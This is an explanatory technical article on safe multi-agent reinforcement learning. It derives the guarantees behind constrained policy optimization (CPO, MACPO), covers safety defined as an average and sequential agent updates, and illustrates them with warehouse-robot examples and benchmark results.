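# Constrained policy optimization for cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning: how the guarantees work, what they assume and how often they hold

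## What problem is safe cooperative multi-agent learning meant to solve?

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought more of it. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in one environment and share one reward, such as the number of orders a fleet of warehouse robots delivers. Safe (or constrained) versions also record harms such as collisions as numbers called costs, and limit how much cost the agents may accumulate. Designers keep costs separate from reward because, in a single score, enough deliveries would offset a crash.

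Warehouse robots sometimes collide. On 16 July 2021, a fire broke out in an online-grocery warehouse in Erith, London. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) attributed it to a collision between three robots on the grid where they ran. About 100 firefighters and 15 fire engines attended, according to London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021), and around 800 staff left the building. Nobody was hurt. Ocado did not describe how it controlled the robots, so the fire is evidence of the hazard but provides little evidence about learned behaviour.

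A much smaller example shows the difficulty for a learning team. Two robots reach a crossing from different sides at the same moment, and each can go or wait. If both go, they collide and both parcels arrive dented. The team earns 1 for each parcel that crosses, and a collision costs each robot 1. Each robot's expected cost must not exceed 0.3. Suppose each robot independently goes with probability 0.5. They collide in 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of crossings, which is within the limit. If only one robot raises its probability of going to 0.6, the rate becomes 0.30, which still meets the limit. If both do, the rate is 0.36 and both robots exceed the limit, although each change was safe on its own.

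### The constrained Markov game

The usual model for such problems is the constrained Markov game, in which several agents share an environment that produces rewards and costs, and each expected total cost has a limit. The model is older than the algorithms examined here, and *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces it to work from 2000 onwards, much of it on competing agents. Gu, Grudzien Kuba and colleagues used a cooperative form of it in *Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning for multi-robot control* (2023) to derive two algorithms, multi-agent constrained policy optimization (MACPO) and MAPPO-Lagrangian, which they had first released in October 2021. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that MACPO combines constrained policy optimization (CPO), a single-agent method with cost limits,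 with a trust-region method that updates the agents in a team one after another.

In their version, the environment is in some state $s$ at each time step, for instance the positions of all robots and parcels. Each agent $i$ picks an action $a_i$, and the actions together form the joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the joint action. All agents receive the same reward $R(s, \mathbf{a})$. Each agent also incurs its own costs $C^i_j(s, a_i)$, where $j$ numbers the kinds of harm that count against it: one for collisions, say, and one for straying into a walkway. A discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks whatever happens later. If $\pi$ stands for the way the whole team behaves, the agents seek to maximize

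$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\Big]$$

subject, for every agent $i$ and every kind of cost $j$, to

$$J^i_j(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t C^i_j(s_t, a_{i,t})\Big] \le c^i_j .$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the randomness in the starting state, the agents' choices and the environment's response, and $c^i_j$ is the cost limit. The team's policy is feasible if every expected cost is within its limit. The slack is the limit minus the expected cost. At the crossing, each robot has a limit of 0.3 and an expected cost of 0.25, so its slack is 0.05.

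Reward here depends on every agent's action, while an agent's cost at each step depends only on the state and its own action. One agent's behaviour can still affect another's expected total cost by changing which states they reach. At the crossing, the collision occurs one step after the robots choose their moves, when both occupy the same square, and each incurs its cost then. B's choice helped produce that state, so A's expected total cost depends on B's behaviour even though B's action is not an input to A's cost function. Defining each agent's cost in terms of its own action affects MACPO's safety proof.

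Some harms are hard to divide into separate costs for each agent. In *SafeDiSTL*, Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026) consider three robots carrying one rigid payload towards an obstacle. To clear it, one robot has to push sideways while the other two keep driving forward. If the payload hits the obstacle, there is no obvious way to divide responsibility among the three, and when training assigns them equal blame, their corrections conflict and they come to a standstill. Zheng and colleagues therefore define a single cost $c(s, \mathbf{a})$ over the joint action, with one budget for the team, and then estimate how strongly each robot's action influenced the violation. They note that earlier work generally assumes a separate, well-defined cost for each agent. That assumption requires the designer to decide who is responsible for what before training starts.

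### Policy, value, advantage and KL divergence

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Robot A's policy at the crossing is to go with probability 0.5 and wait with probability 0.5. The joint policy combines all the agents' policies. Each agent chooses independently given the state, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual action probabilities: $\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid s) = \prod_i \pi^i(a_i \mid s)$.

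The value of a state, $V_\pi(s)$, is the total reward the team can expect from that state onwards if it follows $\pi$. The action value $Q_\pi(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the same expectation when the team first takes the joint action $\mathbf{a}$ and then follows $\pi$. The advantage, $A_\pi(s, \mathbf{a}) = Q_\pi(s, \mathbf{a}) - V_\pi(s)$, measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. Costs have values and advantages defined in the same way, but a positive cost advantage means the action is worse than average. When each robot goes with probability 0.5, and ignoring the discount, the expected reward at the crossing is 1 and each robot's expected cost is 0.25. Subtracting these values from the corresponding action values gives the advantages.

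| A | B | Probability | Reward | Cost to each robot | Reward advantage | Joint-action cost advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| go | go | 0.25 | 2 | 1 | +1 | +0.75 |
| go | wait | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| wait | go | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| wait | wait | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.25 |

The last column depends on both robots' actions. Averaging it over B's actions under B's old policy gives A's own-action cost advantage, which depends only on A's action. This is +0.25 for "go", the average of +0.75 and −0.25, and −0.25 for "wait". These values are accurate as long as B keeps its old policy. Once B starts to go more often, A's "go" becomes more dangerous and its average rises above +0.25.

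Agents estimate advantages from experience that they gathered with their old policies, and those estimates become less reliable the further a new policy departs from the old one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures that departure. For an old policy $p$ and a new policy $q$ in a given state it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p, q) = \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{q(a)} ,$$

which is zero when the two are identical. If A moves from a 0.5 probability of going to 0.6, the divergence is about 0.02. A move from 0.5 to 0.9 changes the probability by four times as much and gives a divergence of about 0.51, some 25 times as large, so the measure punishes big jumps far more than small steps. Since the agents act independently, their divergences add up: if both robots move from 0.5 to 0.6, the joint policy has moved by about 0.04. The KL divergence is also the quantity that limits a single agent's step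 in CPO.

### Centralized training with decentralized execution

Robots on a warehouse floor each see only what their own sensors pick up, but their designers may have much more information to work with during training. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) sorts multi-agent methods by who has which information when. Some methods centralize both training and execution, in effect running the team as one agent with fast and perfect communication, and others centralize neither. The most common kind trains the agents with shared information and then leaves each to act alone. According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the extra information can be anything the agents will lack during execution, such as the other agents' policies or a joint estimate of value. Training usually takes place in a simulator.

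Most methods put the extra information into a critic, a network that estimates values. In the standard form, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the critic may take in the global state and all the agents' actions, while agent $i$'s policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)$ takes in only its own observation $o_i$, and the deployed system drops the critic. At the crossing, the training algorithm can use the fact that A's "go" ended badly because B went too, although A may observe only the aisle in front of it once deployed. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian follow this pattern, with one reward critic for the global state and a separate policy network for each agent.

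Training together lets the robots learn conventions that neither could safely adopt alone. Robots that act independently cannot toss a shared coin to decide who goes, but they can learn that A always goes and B always waits, which earns 1 per crossing with no collisions. Under the cost limit of 0.3, the best joint policy has A always going and B going 30% of the time, for an expected reward of 1.3. Two robots with identical policies can earn only about 1.1, each going with probability 0.55. A limit of 0.3 would make little sense if the harm were a fire, so it matters what a cost limit guarantees.

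### Safe on average

In a constrained Markov game, a policy is "safe" if its expected discounted total cost stays within a limit. Because this is an average over episodes (complete runs of the task), individual episodes can exceed the limit. Suppose the limit is 1. A policy whose cost is 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 8 in the tenth has an average cost of 0.8, so it is feasible even though one episode in ten reaches eight times the limit. A policy whose cost is 1.01 in 99 episodes out of 100 and 0 in the other has an average of 0.9999, so it is also feasible even though it exceeds the limit in almost every episode. The constraint does restrict how often large costs occur. If costs are never negative, a policy with an average of at most 1 can have a cost of 8 or more in at most one episode in eight.

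Even the best policy under an average limit can cause very different amounts of damage from one episode to the next. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example in which moving left brings both reward and damage. With a limit of $c$ on expected damage, the best policy moves left with probability $c/(1+c)$ each time. For $c = 5$, that probability is 5/6, and about a third of episodes contain six or more damaging moves. If the limit of 5 must hold with certainty, the best policy incurs exactly 5 in every episode.

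Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured the gap between average cost and cost in the worst episodes for single agents. They trained five standard safe-learning algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25 per episode, ran each finished policy for 100 episodes, and averaged the cost of the ten worst. On one task CPO, from which MACPO descends, had a mean cost of 19, within budget, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. Across the algorithms and tasks, the worst tenth averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. That range overstates the effect of averaging, since every policy in the comparison except CPO's also exceeded the budget on average, with mean costs of 47 to 87. CPO's result avoids this problem, but it rests on three training runs, and the policies had learned little of the task, earning a reward of 2.9 where the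 best algorithms reached about 25.

Some definitions are stricter. One, given in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), requires the discounted total cost to stay within the limit with probability 1, so in effect no episode may exceed it. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, by Zhang, So and colleagues, defines safety for teams of robots as zero violation. Setting the limit on average cost to zero has the same effect, since costs that are never negative can average zero only if practically every episode has zero cost. Zhang and colleagues report that many existing algorithms train unstably under this requirement. Tetteh and Fleming found that tightening the constraints on a navigation task full of hazards eliminated the reward before the worst episodes came within the limit, although on simulated running tasks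 they could control the worst episodes without losing the reward.

Discounting can also let a harmful policy satisfy the constraint. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at step 300 adds only 0.05 to the total, so a limit on the discounted sum tolerates late accidents much more than early ones. Zheng and colleagues therefore sum their costs without a discount, so an episode's worst violation counts in full whenever it occurs.

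### Three promises

An algorithm for constrained Markov games produces a sequence of joint policies $\pi_0, \pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$, each updating the one before, and its designers can offer different guarantees about that sequence.

Monotonic improvement means that expected reward $J$ never falls between policy updates, so $J(\pi_{k+1}) \ge J(\pi_k)$ for every update $k$. A single episode can still go worse than the last one, and expected reward can stay at a poor level forever.

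**Every policy during training is feasible.** This means $J^i_j(\pi_k) \le c^i_j$ for every $k$, agent and cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines safety during learning this way, and the constraints again hold in expectation, not necessarily in every episode. An agent that knows nothing about its environment cannot tell a safe policy from an unsafe one, so the paper assumes at the outset that at least one policy is safe under every model of the environment that prior knowledge allows.

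Vignola and colleagues observe that many algorithms for constrained problems ensure only that the final policy satisfies the constraints, and may violate them during training.

Safety during training matters more when agents learn in the real world than when they learn in a simulator. A simulated collision only wastes computing time, so the final policy is the one that needs to be safe around real shelves and people. A robot that keeps learning on the warehouse floor can cause real harm with every infeasible policy it tries. The guarantee that reward won't fall can also conflict with the guarantees about cost. A team that starts out driving too fast may have to deliver fewer parcels to become safe, so an algorithm that begins with an infeasible policy cannot always correct the violation without reducing reward.

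Gu and colleagues claim the two stronger guarantees, monotonic improvement and constraint satisfaction at every iteration, for an algorithm they analyse theoretically. They present MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian as "approximations to the theoretical solution".

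## How can a single agent raise its reward while keeping its costs within a limit?

Gu and colleagues' theoretical algorithm extends an earlier single-agent policy update. In that update, the agent uses data from its old policy to predict the reward and cost of a candidate policy. Any guarantee about the result requires a bound on the prediction error.

### Predicting a new policy's reward

In a simple example, a single warehouse robot makes two decisions. It chooses between a narrow aisle and a wide one, and if it takes the narrow aisle, it then drives either fast or slowly. Driving fast through the narrow aisle delivers the parcel early, for a reward of 1, but scrapes the shelving, for a cost of 1. Any other combination of choices has zero reward and zero cost. Under its old policy, the robot takes the narrow aisle with probability 0.5 and, once there, drives fast with probability 0.5.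 Without discounting, its expected reward and expected cost are both 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The robot can estimate advantages by running this policy. Being in the narrow aisle is worth 0.5 and being at the starting point is worth 0.25, so choosing the narrow aisle has an advantage of +0.25 and choosing the wide one −0.25. Inside the narrow aisle, driving fast has an advantage of +0.5 and driving slowly −0.5.

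The performance-difference identity connects these old advantages to the reward of any new policy $\pi'$:

$$J(\pi') = J(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t A_\pi(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

The subscript on $\mathbb{E}$ means that the states and actions come from running $\pi'$, while the advantages are still those of $\pi$. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) takes the identity from a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford and proves it in a few lines. An action's advantage is, on average, the reward it brings plus $\gamma V_\pi(s_{t+1})$ minus $V_\pi(s_t)$. In the discounted sum, each state's value is added once and subtracted once, so all of them cancel except the value of the starting state. This leaves the total reward under $\pi'$ minus $V_\pi(s_0)$, and the average of $V_\pi(s_0)$ is $J(\pi)$.

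Grouping the sum by state gives

$$J(\pi') = J(\pi) + \sum_s \rho_{\pi'}(s) \sum_a \pi'(a \mid s)\, A_\pi(s,a),$$

where $\rho_{\pi'}(s) = \sum_t \gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi')$ is the discounted number of visits that the new policy pays to state $s$. If the new policy's actions had a non-negative average advantage in every state, the reward could not fall, however often the agent visited each one. Schulman and colleagues point out that this is usually out of reach when an agent estimates its advantages from data, because some states will come out negative. The weights $\rho_{\pi'}$ then matter, and the agent cannot measure them without running the policy it is trying to assess.

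The surrogate replaces them with the old policy's visits, which the agent has already sampled:

$$L_\pi(\pi') = J(\pi) + \sum_s \rho_\pi(s) \sum_a \pi'(a \mid s)\, A_\pi(s,a).$$

Suppose the robot raises both of its probabilities from 0.5 to 0.6. At the start, the new policy's average advantage is 0.6 × 0.25 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05. In the narrow aisle it is 0.1, and the old policy got there half the time, so the surrogate is 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. The true reward is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The surrogate is 0.01 too low because it uses the old policy's 50% chance of entering the narrow aisle, while the new policy enters it 60% of the time.

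### Why the error shrinks faster than the gain

If the robot raises both probabilities by $h$, the surrogate is $0.25 + h$ and the true reward is $(0.5 + h)^2 = 0.25 + h + h^2$. The predicted gain is therefore $h$, and the error is $h^2$.

| Change $h$ | Surrogate | True reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.2601 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.16 |

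Schulman and colleagues prove this in general by comparing the old and new policies when both run on the same random numbers, so that they choose the same action unless the change in probabilities makes them differ. In the example, they differ at any one decision with probability $h$. The surrogate values each new action by what would follow under the old policy, so it accounts correctly for a single disagreement. It is wrong only when the policies disagree about the aisle, which puts the robot somewhere the old policy would not have been, and then disagree again about the speed. Both disagreements occur with probability $h \times h$.

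For longer tasks, let $\alpha$ be the largest probability of disagreement in any state, which equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities. Two quantities limit the error at step $t$. One is how much the new policy's actions can gain or lose on average in a single state. The old policy's own average advantage is zero, so this is at most $2\alpha \max|A_\pi|$. The other is the probability that some earlier disagreement has already taken the agent to a different state, which is at most $1 - (1-\alpha)^t$, or roughly $\alpha t$ when $\alpha$ is small. Their product contains $\alpha^2$. Adding up the errors over all steps, with the discount, gives

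$$|J(\pi') - L_\pi(\pi')| \le \frac{4\gamma \max_{s,a}|A_\pi(s,a)|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, \alpha^2 .$$

The factor $(1-\gamma)^2$ makes the bound grow quickly as $\gamma$ approaches 1, because a longer task gives the policies more time to diverge and the consequences more time to add up.

Since $\alpha^2$ is never larger than the largest KL divergence over states, the bound also holds in the form that Schulman and colleagues use:

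$$J(\pi') \ge L_\pi(\pi') - C \max_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi'(\cdot \mid s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma \max_{s,a}|A_\pi(s,a)|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The KL divergence appears here without a square because it is already of second order. For the robot's 50–50 choices it is about $2h^2$.

### Why maximizing the bound cannot lower the reward

Call the right-hand side of the last inequality $M_k(\pi)$ when the old policy is $\pi_k$. If the agent chooses as its next policy the one that maximizes $M_k$, then

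$$J(\pi_{k+1}) \ge M_k(\pi_{k+1}) \ge M_k(\pi_k) = J(\pi_k).$$

The first inequality is the bound. The second holds because the agent could always have kept the old policy, so the maximum is at least as high as the old policy's score. The equality holds because the old policy has no divergence from itself and no average advantage over itself. The argument also holds for any new policy that scores at least as well as $\pi_k$, even if it doesn't reach the maximum.

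Nothing so far rules out an agent that never changes its policy. The agent can improve because, for small steps, the gain grows in proportion to the step size $h$ and the penalty in proportion to $h^2$. In the aisle example, it maximizes roughly $h - 2Ch^2$. If $C$ were 100, the best step would be $h = 0.0025$, which raises the score by 0.00125. A larger $C$ would shrink the best step but never to zero. If the penalty were $100h$ instead, every step would lower the score and the robot would never change its policy. An extension to several agents has to preserve this difference, because taking smaller steps doesn't make an error proportional to $h$ negligible next to the gain.

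The guarantee assumes that the agent knows the advantages exactly, and Schulman and colleagues state that their theory leaves out estimation error. It also allows only very small steps, because $C$ is large at practical settings. Their algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), therefore drops the penalty and maximizes the surrogate over a trust region, the set of policies whose average KL divergence from the old one is at most a chosen number $\delta$. They replaced the maximum over all states with an average over visited states because an agent can't check the maximum from samples. They could run the version with the maximum only on cart-pole balancing, where it learned somewhat more slowly than TRPO, and they concluded that the two limits have a similar effect. They report that TRPO tends to improve monotonically, a weaker claim than the one they proved for the penalized version.

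*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) narrowed the gap between the theory and the algorithm by deriving an improvement bound that penalizes the average divergence. It used this result to bound how far the reward can fall in one TRPO update. Constrained policy optimization relies on a bound of the same kind.

### Applying the bound to costs

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, applied this reasoning to costs. With only one agent, cost $j$ has expected total $J_j(\pi)$, limit $c_j$ and advantage $A^j_\pi$. The cost surrogate $L^j_\pi(\pi')$ has the same form as the reward surrogate, with costs in place of rewards. The agent now needs a limit on how far the true cost can lie above the prediction:

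$$J_j(\pi') \le L^j_\pi(\pi') + \frac{2\gamma\,\varepsilon_j}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, \bar D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi', \pi), \qquad \varepsilon_j = \max_s \Big| \sum_a \pi'(a \mid s) A^j_\pi(s,a) \Big| .$$

Here $\bar D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the probability of disagreement, averaged over the states the old policy visits. $\varepsilon_j$ is the largest absolute value that the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions takes in any state.

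The agent can use this bound safely by leaving room below the cost limit for the surrogate's error. It accepts only policies whose surrogate cost plus a penalty is within the limit, and it subtracts a similar penalty from the reward surrogate. Achiam and colleagues show that if the agent starts from a feasible policy and the penalties are large enough, these updates keep it feasible and never lower its reward. The update always has a solution, since the agent can keep its old policy.

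The penalty can be written as a coefficient times the square root of the average KL divergence, which is of first order in the policy change. The penalty as a whole is still of second order because its coefficient includes $\varepsilon_j$, which shrinks as the new policy approaches the old one. If a designer replaces $\varepsilon_j$ with a constant that covers every candidate policy, the guarantee still holds, but the penalty no longer shrinks faster than the gain. An agent with no slack left in its cost limit could then be unable to change its policy at all.

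Even without that problem the penalties are steep when $\gamma$ is close to 1, and the steps are small. Achiam and colleagues therefore did what TRPO does and replaced the penalties with a trust region. The resulting algorithm, CPO, chooses the next policy by solving

$$\max_\pi\; L_{\pi_k}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L^j_{\pi_k}(\pi) \le c_j \text{ for every } j, \qquad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi, \pi_k) \le \delta ,$$

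where $\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence averaged over the old policy's states, with the new policy in first place this time.

The limit now applies to the surrogate cost, with no margin for its error in predicting the true cost. In the aisle example, raising both probabilities to 0.6 gives a surrogate cost of 0.35. If the robot's cost limit is also 0.35, CPO accepts this update as long as the trust region is wide enough. The true cost is 0.36, so the robot exceeds its limit even though the update meets all of CPO's conditions.

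### How far a CPO update can exceed the limit

Achiam and colleagues bound the violation in the worst case:

$$J_j(\pi_{k+1}) \le c_j + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_j}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_j$ is computed with $\pi_{k+1}$ as the new policy and $\pi_k$ as the old one. The result follows from the cost bound. The update keeps the surrogate cost at or below $c_j$, and an average KL divergence of at most $\delta$ keeps the average probability of disagreement at or below $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. Multiplying this by $2\gamma\varepsilon_j/(1-\gamma)^2$ gives the second term. The same steps show that the reward can fall by at most a similar amount, with $\varepsilon$ computed from reward advantages. These guarantees assume that the update problem is solved exactly with exact advantages. Even then, the new policy can exceed the cost limit, but by no more than the second term.

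The settings in Achiam and colleagues' own experiments give a sense of scale. They used $\gamma = 0.995$ and $\delta = 0.01$, and for a simulated humanoid robot they set a cost limit of 10, where each step in an unsafe area costs 1. Suppose that $\varepsilon_j$ is 0.01, so that in no state do the new policy's actions change the expected future cost by more than a hundredth of one unsafe step. Then

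$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02} \times 0.995 \times 0.01}{0.005^2} \approx \frac{0.00141}{0.000025} \approx 56 ,$$

and the bound allows an expected cost of up to 66 under a limit of 10. An agent that spent every step in the unsafe area would have a discounted total of 200. If $\varepsilon_j$ were 0.034, the bound would already be above 200 and would exclude nothing.

The figure of 66 is a worst-case bound, and CPO's actual cost can be far lower. Still, at these settings the proof gives little assurance that CPO keeps its limits, so that has to be tested in experiments. Subtracting the possible violation from the limit beforehand would not help here, because 10 − 56 is negative and no policy has a negative cost. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* warns that even a limit of zero may lead to poor reward.

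The worst-case violation does not grow with the number of updates, because the bound for each update that solves the problem is measured from the limit $c_j$. This guarantee fails when a bad step leaves the agent so far over the limit that no policy in the trust region satisfies the constraint. CPO then takes a recovery step chosen only to reduce the cost, so the reward can fall.

In their abstract, Achiam and colleagues claim "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration", which fits the bound. When comparing their method with earlier work, they claim that it guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training, but this is true only of the penalized update, which they did not run.

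### CPO in practice

The neural network implementation makes further approximations to the update problem. It replaces the reward and cost surrogates with linear approximations around the current policy, and the KL divergence with a quadratic one. It solves this simpler problem, then shrinks the step until the surrogate constraints, estimated from samples, hold. Because these approximations could cause violations, Achiam and colleagues added a margin called cost shaping. A second network predicts the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next few steps (20 for the humanoid), and the algorithm adds this probability to the cost. The agent therefore uses up some of its cost limit as it approaches danger, before any harm occurs.

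Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated robots that ran in circles next to a forbidden zone or collected apples among bombs. CPO brought the cost close to the limit and kept it there. They compared it with a method that gradually learns a Lagrange multiplier, which sets how heavily the agent is penalized for cost. That method usually ended within the limit but sometimes exceeded it during training. In one case, a four-legged robot learned to run at around iteration 350 and its cost rose faster than the multiplier. Fixed multipliers did worse. For the same robot, a multiplier of 1 led to large violations and a multiplier of 5 produced an agent that earned no reward. In most of these tests, however, Achiam and colleagues compared the limit with the shaped cost, which is higher than the true cost. When they ran CPO without shaping, the true cost was still nearly within the limit.

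CPO did much worse on harder tasks. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran it on 18 robot tasks from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated environments with randomly placed hazards. The limit was an average of 25 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. They divided each algorithm's excess over the limit at the end of training by that of PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores costs. CPO's average was 0.593, so it removed only about 40% of the excess. Two methods with learned Lagrange multipliers scored 0.018 and 0.026. CPO earned 78% of PPO's reward, compared with 24% and 33% for those two methods, but it broke the limit. On the tasks with a four-legged robot, CPO's excess was slightly larger than PPO's.

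Ray and colleagues blamed CPO's approximation errors and inferred that the tasks were harder than those in the 2017 tests. Achiam is an author of both studies, so the criticism does not come from a rival group. Still, Ray and colleagues ran each task with only three random seeds and tuned the settings by hand. They also left out cost shaping, which may explain part of the result, although CPO had come close to its cost limits without shaping on the easier tasks. The Lagrangian methods had a better record than CPO in 2019, even though they had no comparable guarantee for each update.

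Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, compared their own algorithm, IP3O, with CPO and other baselines on three sets of simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25. On one set, in which robots move near boundaries or gather objects, they report that most of the algorithms struggled to find a consistently safe policy because training oscillated near the limit. Like Ray and colleagues, they attribute CPO's weaknesses to approximation errors, but their discussion of the results does not single out its violations. IP3O also broke the limit frequently on navigation tasks when they set it to favour reward. CPO has stayed within its limits in some experiments, including one of Tetteh and Fleming's navigation tasks, and exceeded them by a wide margin in others, and its violation bound is too loose to predict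 which will happen.

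## Why do the agents update one at a time?

CPO predicts the effect of a new policy by assuming that nothing else changes, but in a team the other agents are learning too. The two robots at the crossing each made a change that was safe on its own, but together the changes broke their cost limits. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Kuba and colleagues, 2023) gives a game without costs in which changes that would each raise the reward on their own can lower it when made together. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, once, and share a reward of 0 if both choose 0, 2 if exactly one chooses 1, and −1 if both choose 1.

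Suppose both agents always choose 0. The reward rises to 2 if one of them switches to 1, but falls to −1, the lowest in the game, if both do. Zhong and colleagues show that the agents also end up at −1 when their starting policies are partly random, as long as both choose 0 with a probability above 0.6. At 0.7, for example, the team's expected reward is 0.75. If its partner's policy stays the same, an agent can expect 1.1 from choosing 1 and 0.6 from choosing 0, so both agents move to always choosing 1 and the reward falls to −1.

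If the agents take turns, agent 1 switches to action 1 as before. Agent 2 then evaluates its actions given agent 1's new policy. Action 0 now earns the team 2 and action 1 earns −1, so agent 2 chooses action 0.

Smaller steps would also have avoided the loss. If both agents start at 0 and raise their probability of choosing 1 to $h$, the expected reward is $4h - 5h^2$. Each agent correctly predicts a gain of $2h$ from its own change, and the term $-5h^2$ comes from both changing at once. This term outweighs the combined gain of $4h$ only when $h$ exceeds 0.8. But the agents don't know in advance how small their steps need to be.

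Agents that update together can lower the expected reward even when a trust region limits each update. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the reward is the product of two numbers, one chosen by each agent. The agents draw their numbers from normal distributions with variance 1 and means of −0.25 and 0.25, so the expected reward is about −0.06. A KL limit of 0.5 lets each mean move by up to 1. Agent 1 moves up to 0.75 because agent 2's mean is positive, and agent 2 moves down to −0.75 because agent 1's mean is negative. The expected reward falls to about −0.56. If agent 2 waits for agent 1's update, it moves up to 1.25 instead, and the expected reward rises to about 0.94. With a KL limit below 0.125, updating together would not have lowered the expected reward in this example.

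### Splitting the joint advantage

The mathematics behind taking turns is an identity that divides the joint advantage among the agents in some order. Number the agents 1 to $n$ in that order. Let $Q^{1:m}_\pi(s, a_1, \dots, a_m)$ be the team's expected total reward when the first $m$ agents take the given actions in state $s$, the others draw theirs from their old policies, and everyone follows $\pi$ afterwards. With $m = 0$ this is the state's value $V_\pi(s)$, and with $m = n$ it is the ordinary action value $Q_\pi(s, \mathbf{a})$. Agent $m$'s share of the advantage is the difference that its action makes once the actions of its predecessors are fixed:

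$$A^m_\pi(s, a_1, \dots, a_m) = Q^{1:m}_\pi(s, a_1, \dots, a_m) - Q^{1:m-1}_\pi(s, a_1, \dots, a_{m-1}).$$

The multi-agent advantage decomposition states that these shares add up to the joint advantage:

$$A_\pi(s, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_{m=1}^{n} A^m_\pi(s, a_1, \dots, a_m).$$

This holds because the sum is $(Q^{1:1}_\pi - V_\pi) + (Q^{1:2}_\pi - Q^{1:1}_\pi) + \dots + (Q_\pi - Q^{1:n-1}_\pi)$. Every intermediate term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves $Q_\pi - V_\pi$, the joint advantage.

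In the first game, with both agents choosing 0 with probability 0.7, the shares are as follows.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Reward | Joint advantage | Agent 1's share | Agent 2's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.15 | −0.60 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | +1.25 | −0.15 | +1.40 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | +1.25 | +0.35 | +0.90 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1.75 | +0.35 | −2.10 |

Agent 2's share for choosing 1 is −2.10 if agent 1 also chose 1, and +1.40 otherwise. When both agents evaluate the action against old policies, each gets an estimate of +0.35, and neither estimate shows the harm from choosing it together.

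The identity holds for any cooperative Markov game, whereas some other cooperative methods have to assume a particular form for the joint value. Value-decomposition networks (VDN) treat it as a sum of individual values, and QMIX assumes that it rises whenever any one agent's individual value rises. The example game satisfies neither assumption, because agent 2's better action depends on agent 1's. The decomposition needs no such assumption because each agent's share depends on the actions of earlier agents. The shares therefore also depend on the order of the agents. When agent 1 chooses 1 and agent 2 chooses 0, agent 1's share is 0.35 if it comes first and 1.40 if it comes second, so neither figure is an absolute measure of agent 1's contribution.

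### The sequential update

Kuba and colleagues turn the identity into an algorithm. In each round, the algorithm computes the joint advantage of the old joint policy $\pi_k$ for every state and joint action, and draws a random order of the agents. The agents then update one after another. Agent $m$ scores a candidate policy $\pi^m$ by its surrogate gain,

$$G^m_k(\pi^m) = \sum_s \rho_{\pi_k}(s)\; \mathbb{E}\big[A^m_{\pi_k}(s, a_1, \dots, a_m)\big],$$

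where agents 1 to $m-1$ draw their actions from the policies they have just adopted and agent $m$ draws its action from the candidate. The states are still those that the old joint policy visited. The agent then chooses

$$\pi^m_{k+1} = \arg\max_{\pi^m}\Big[\, G^m_k(\pi^m) - C \max_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^m_k(\cdot \mid s), \pi^m(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big],$$

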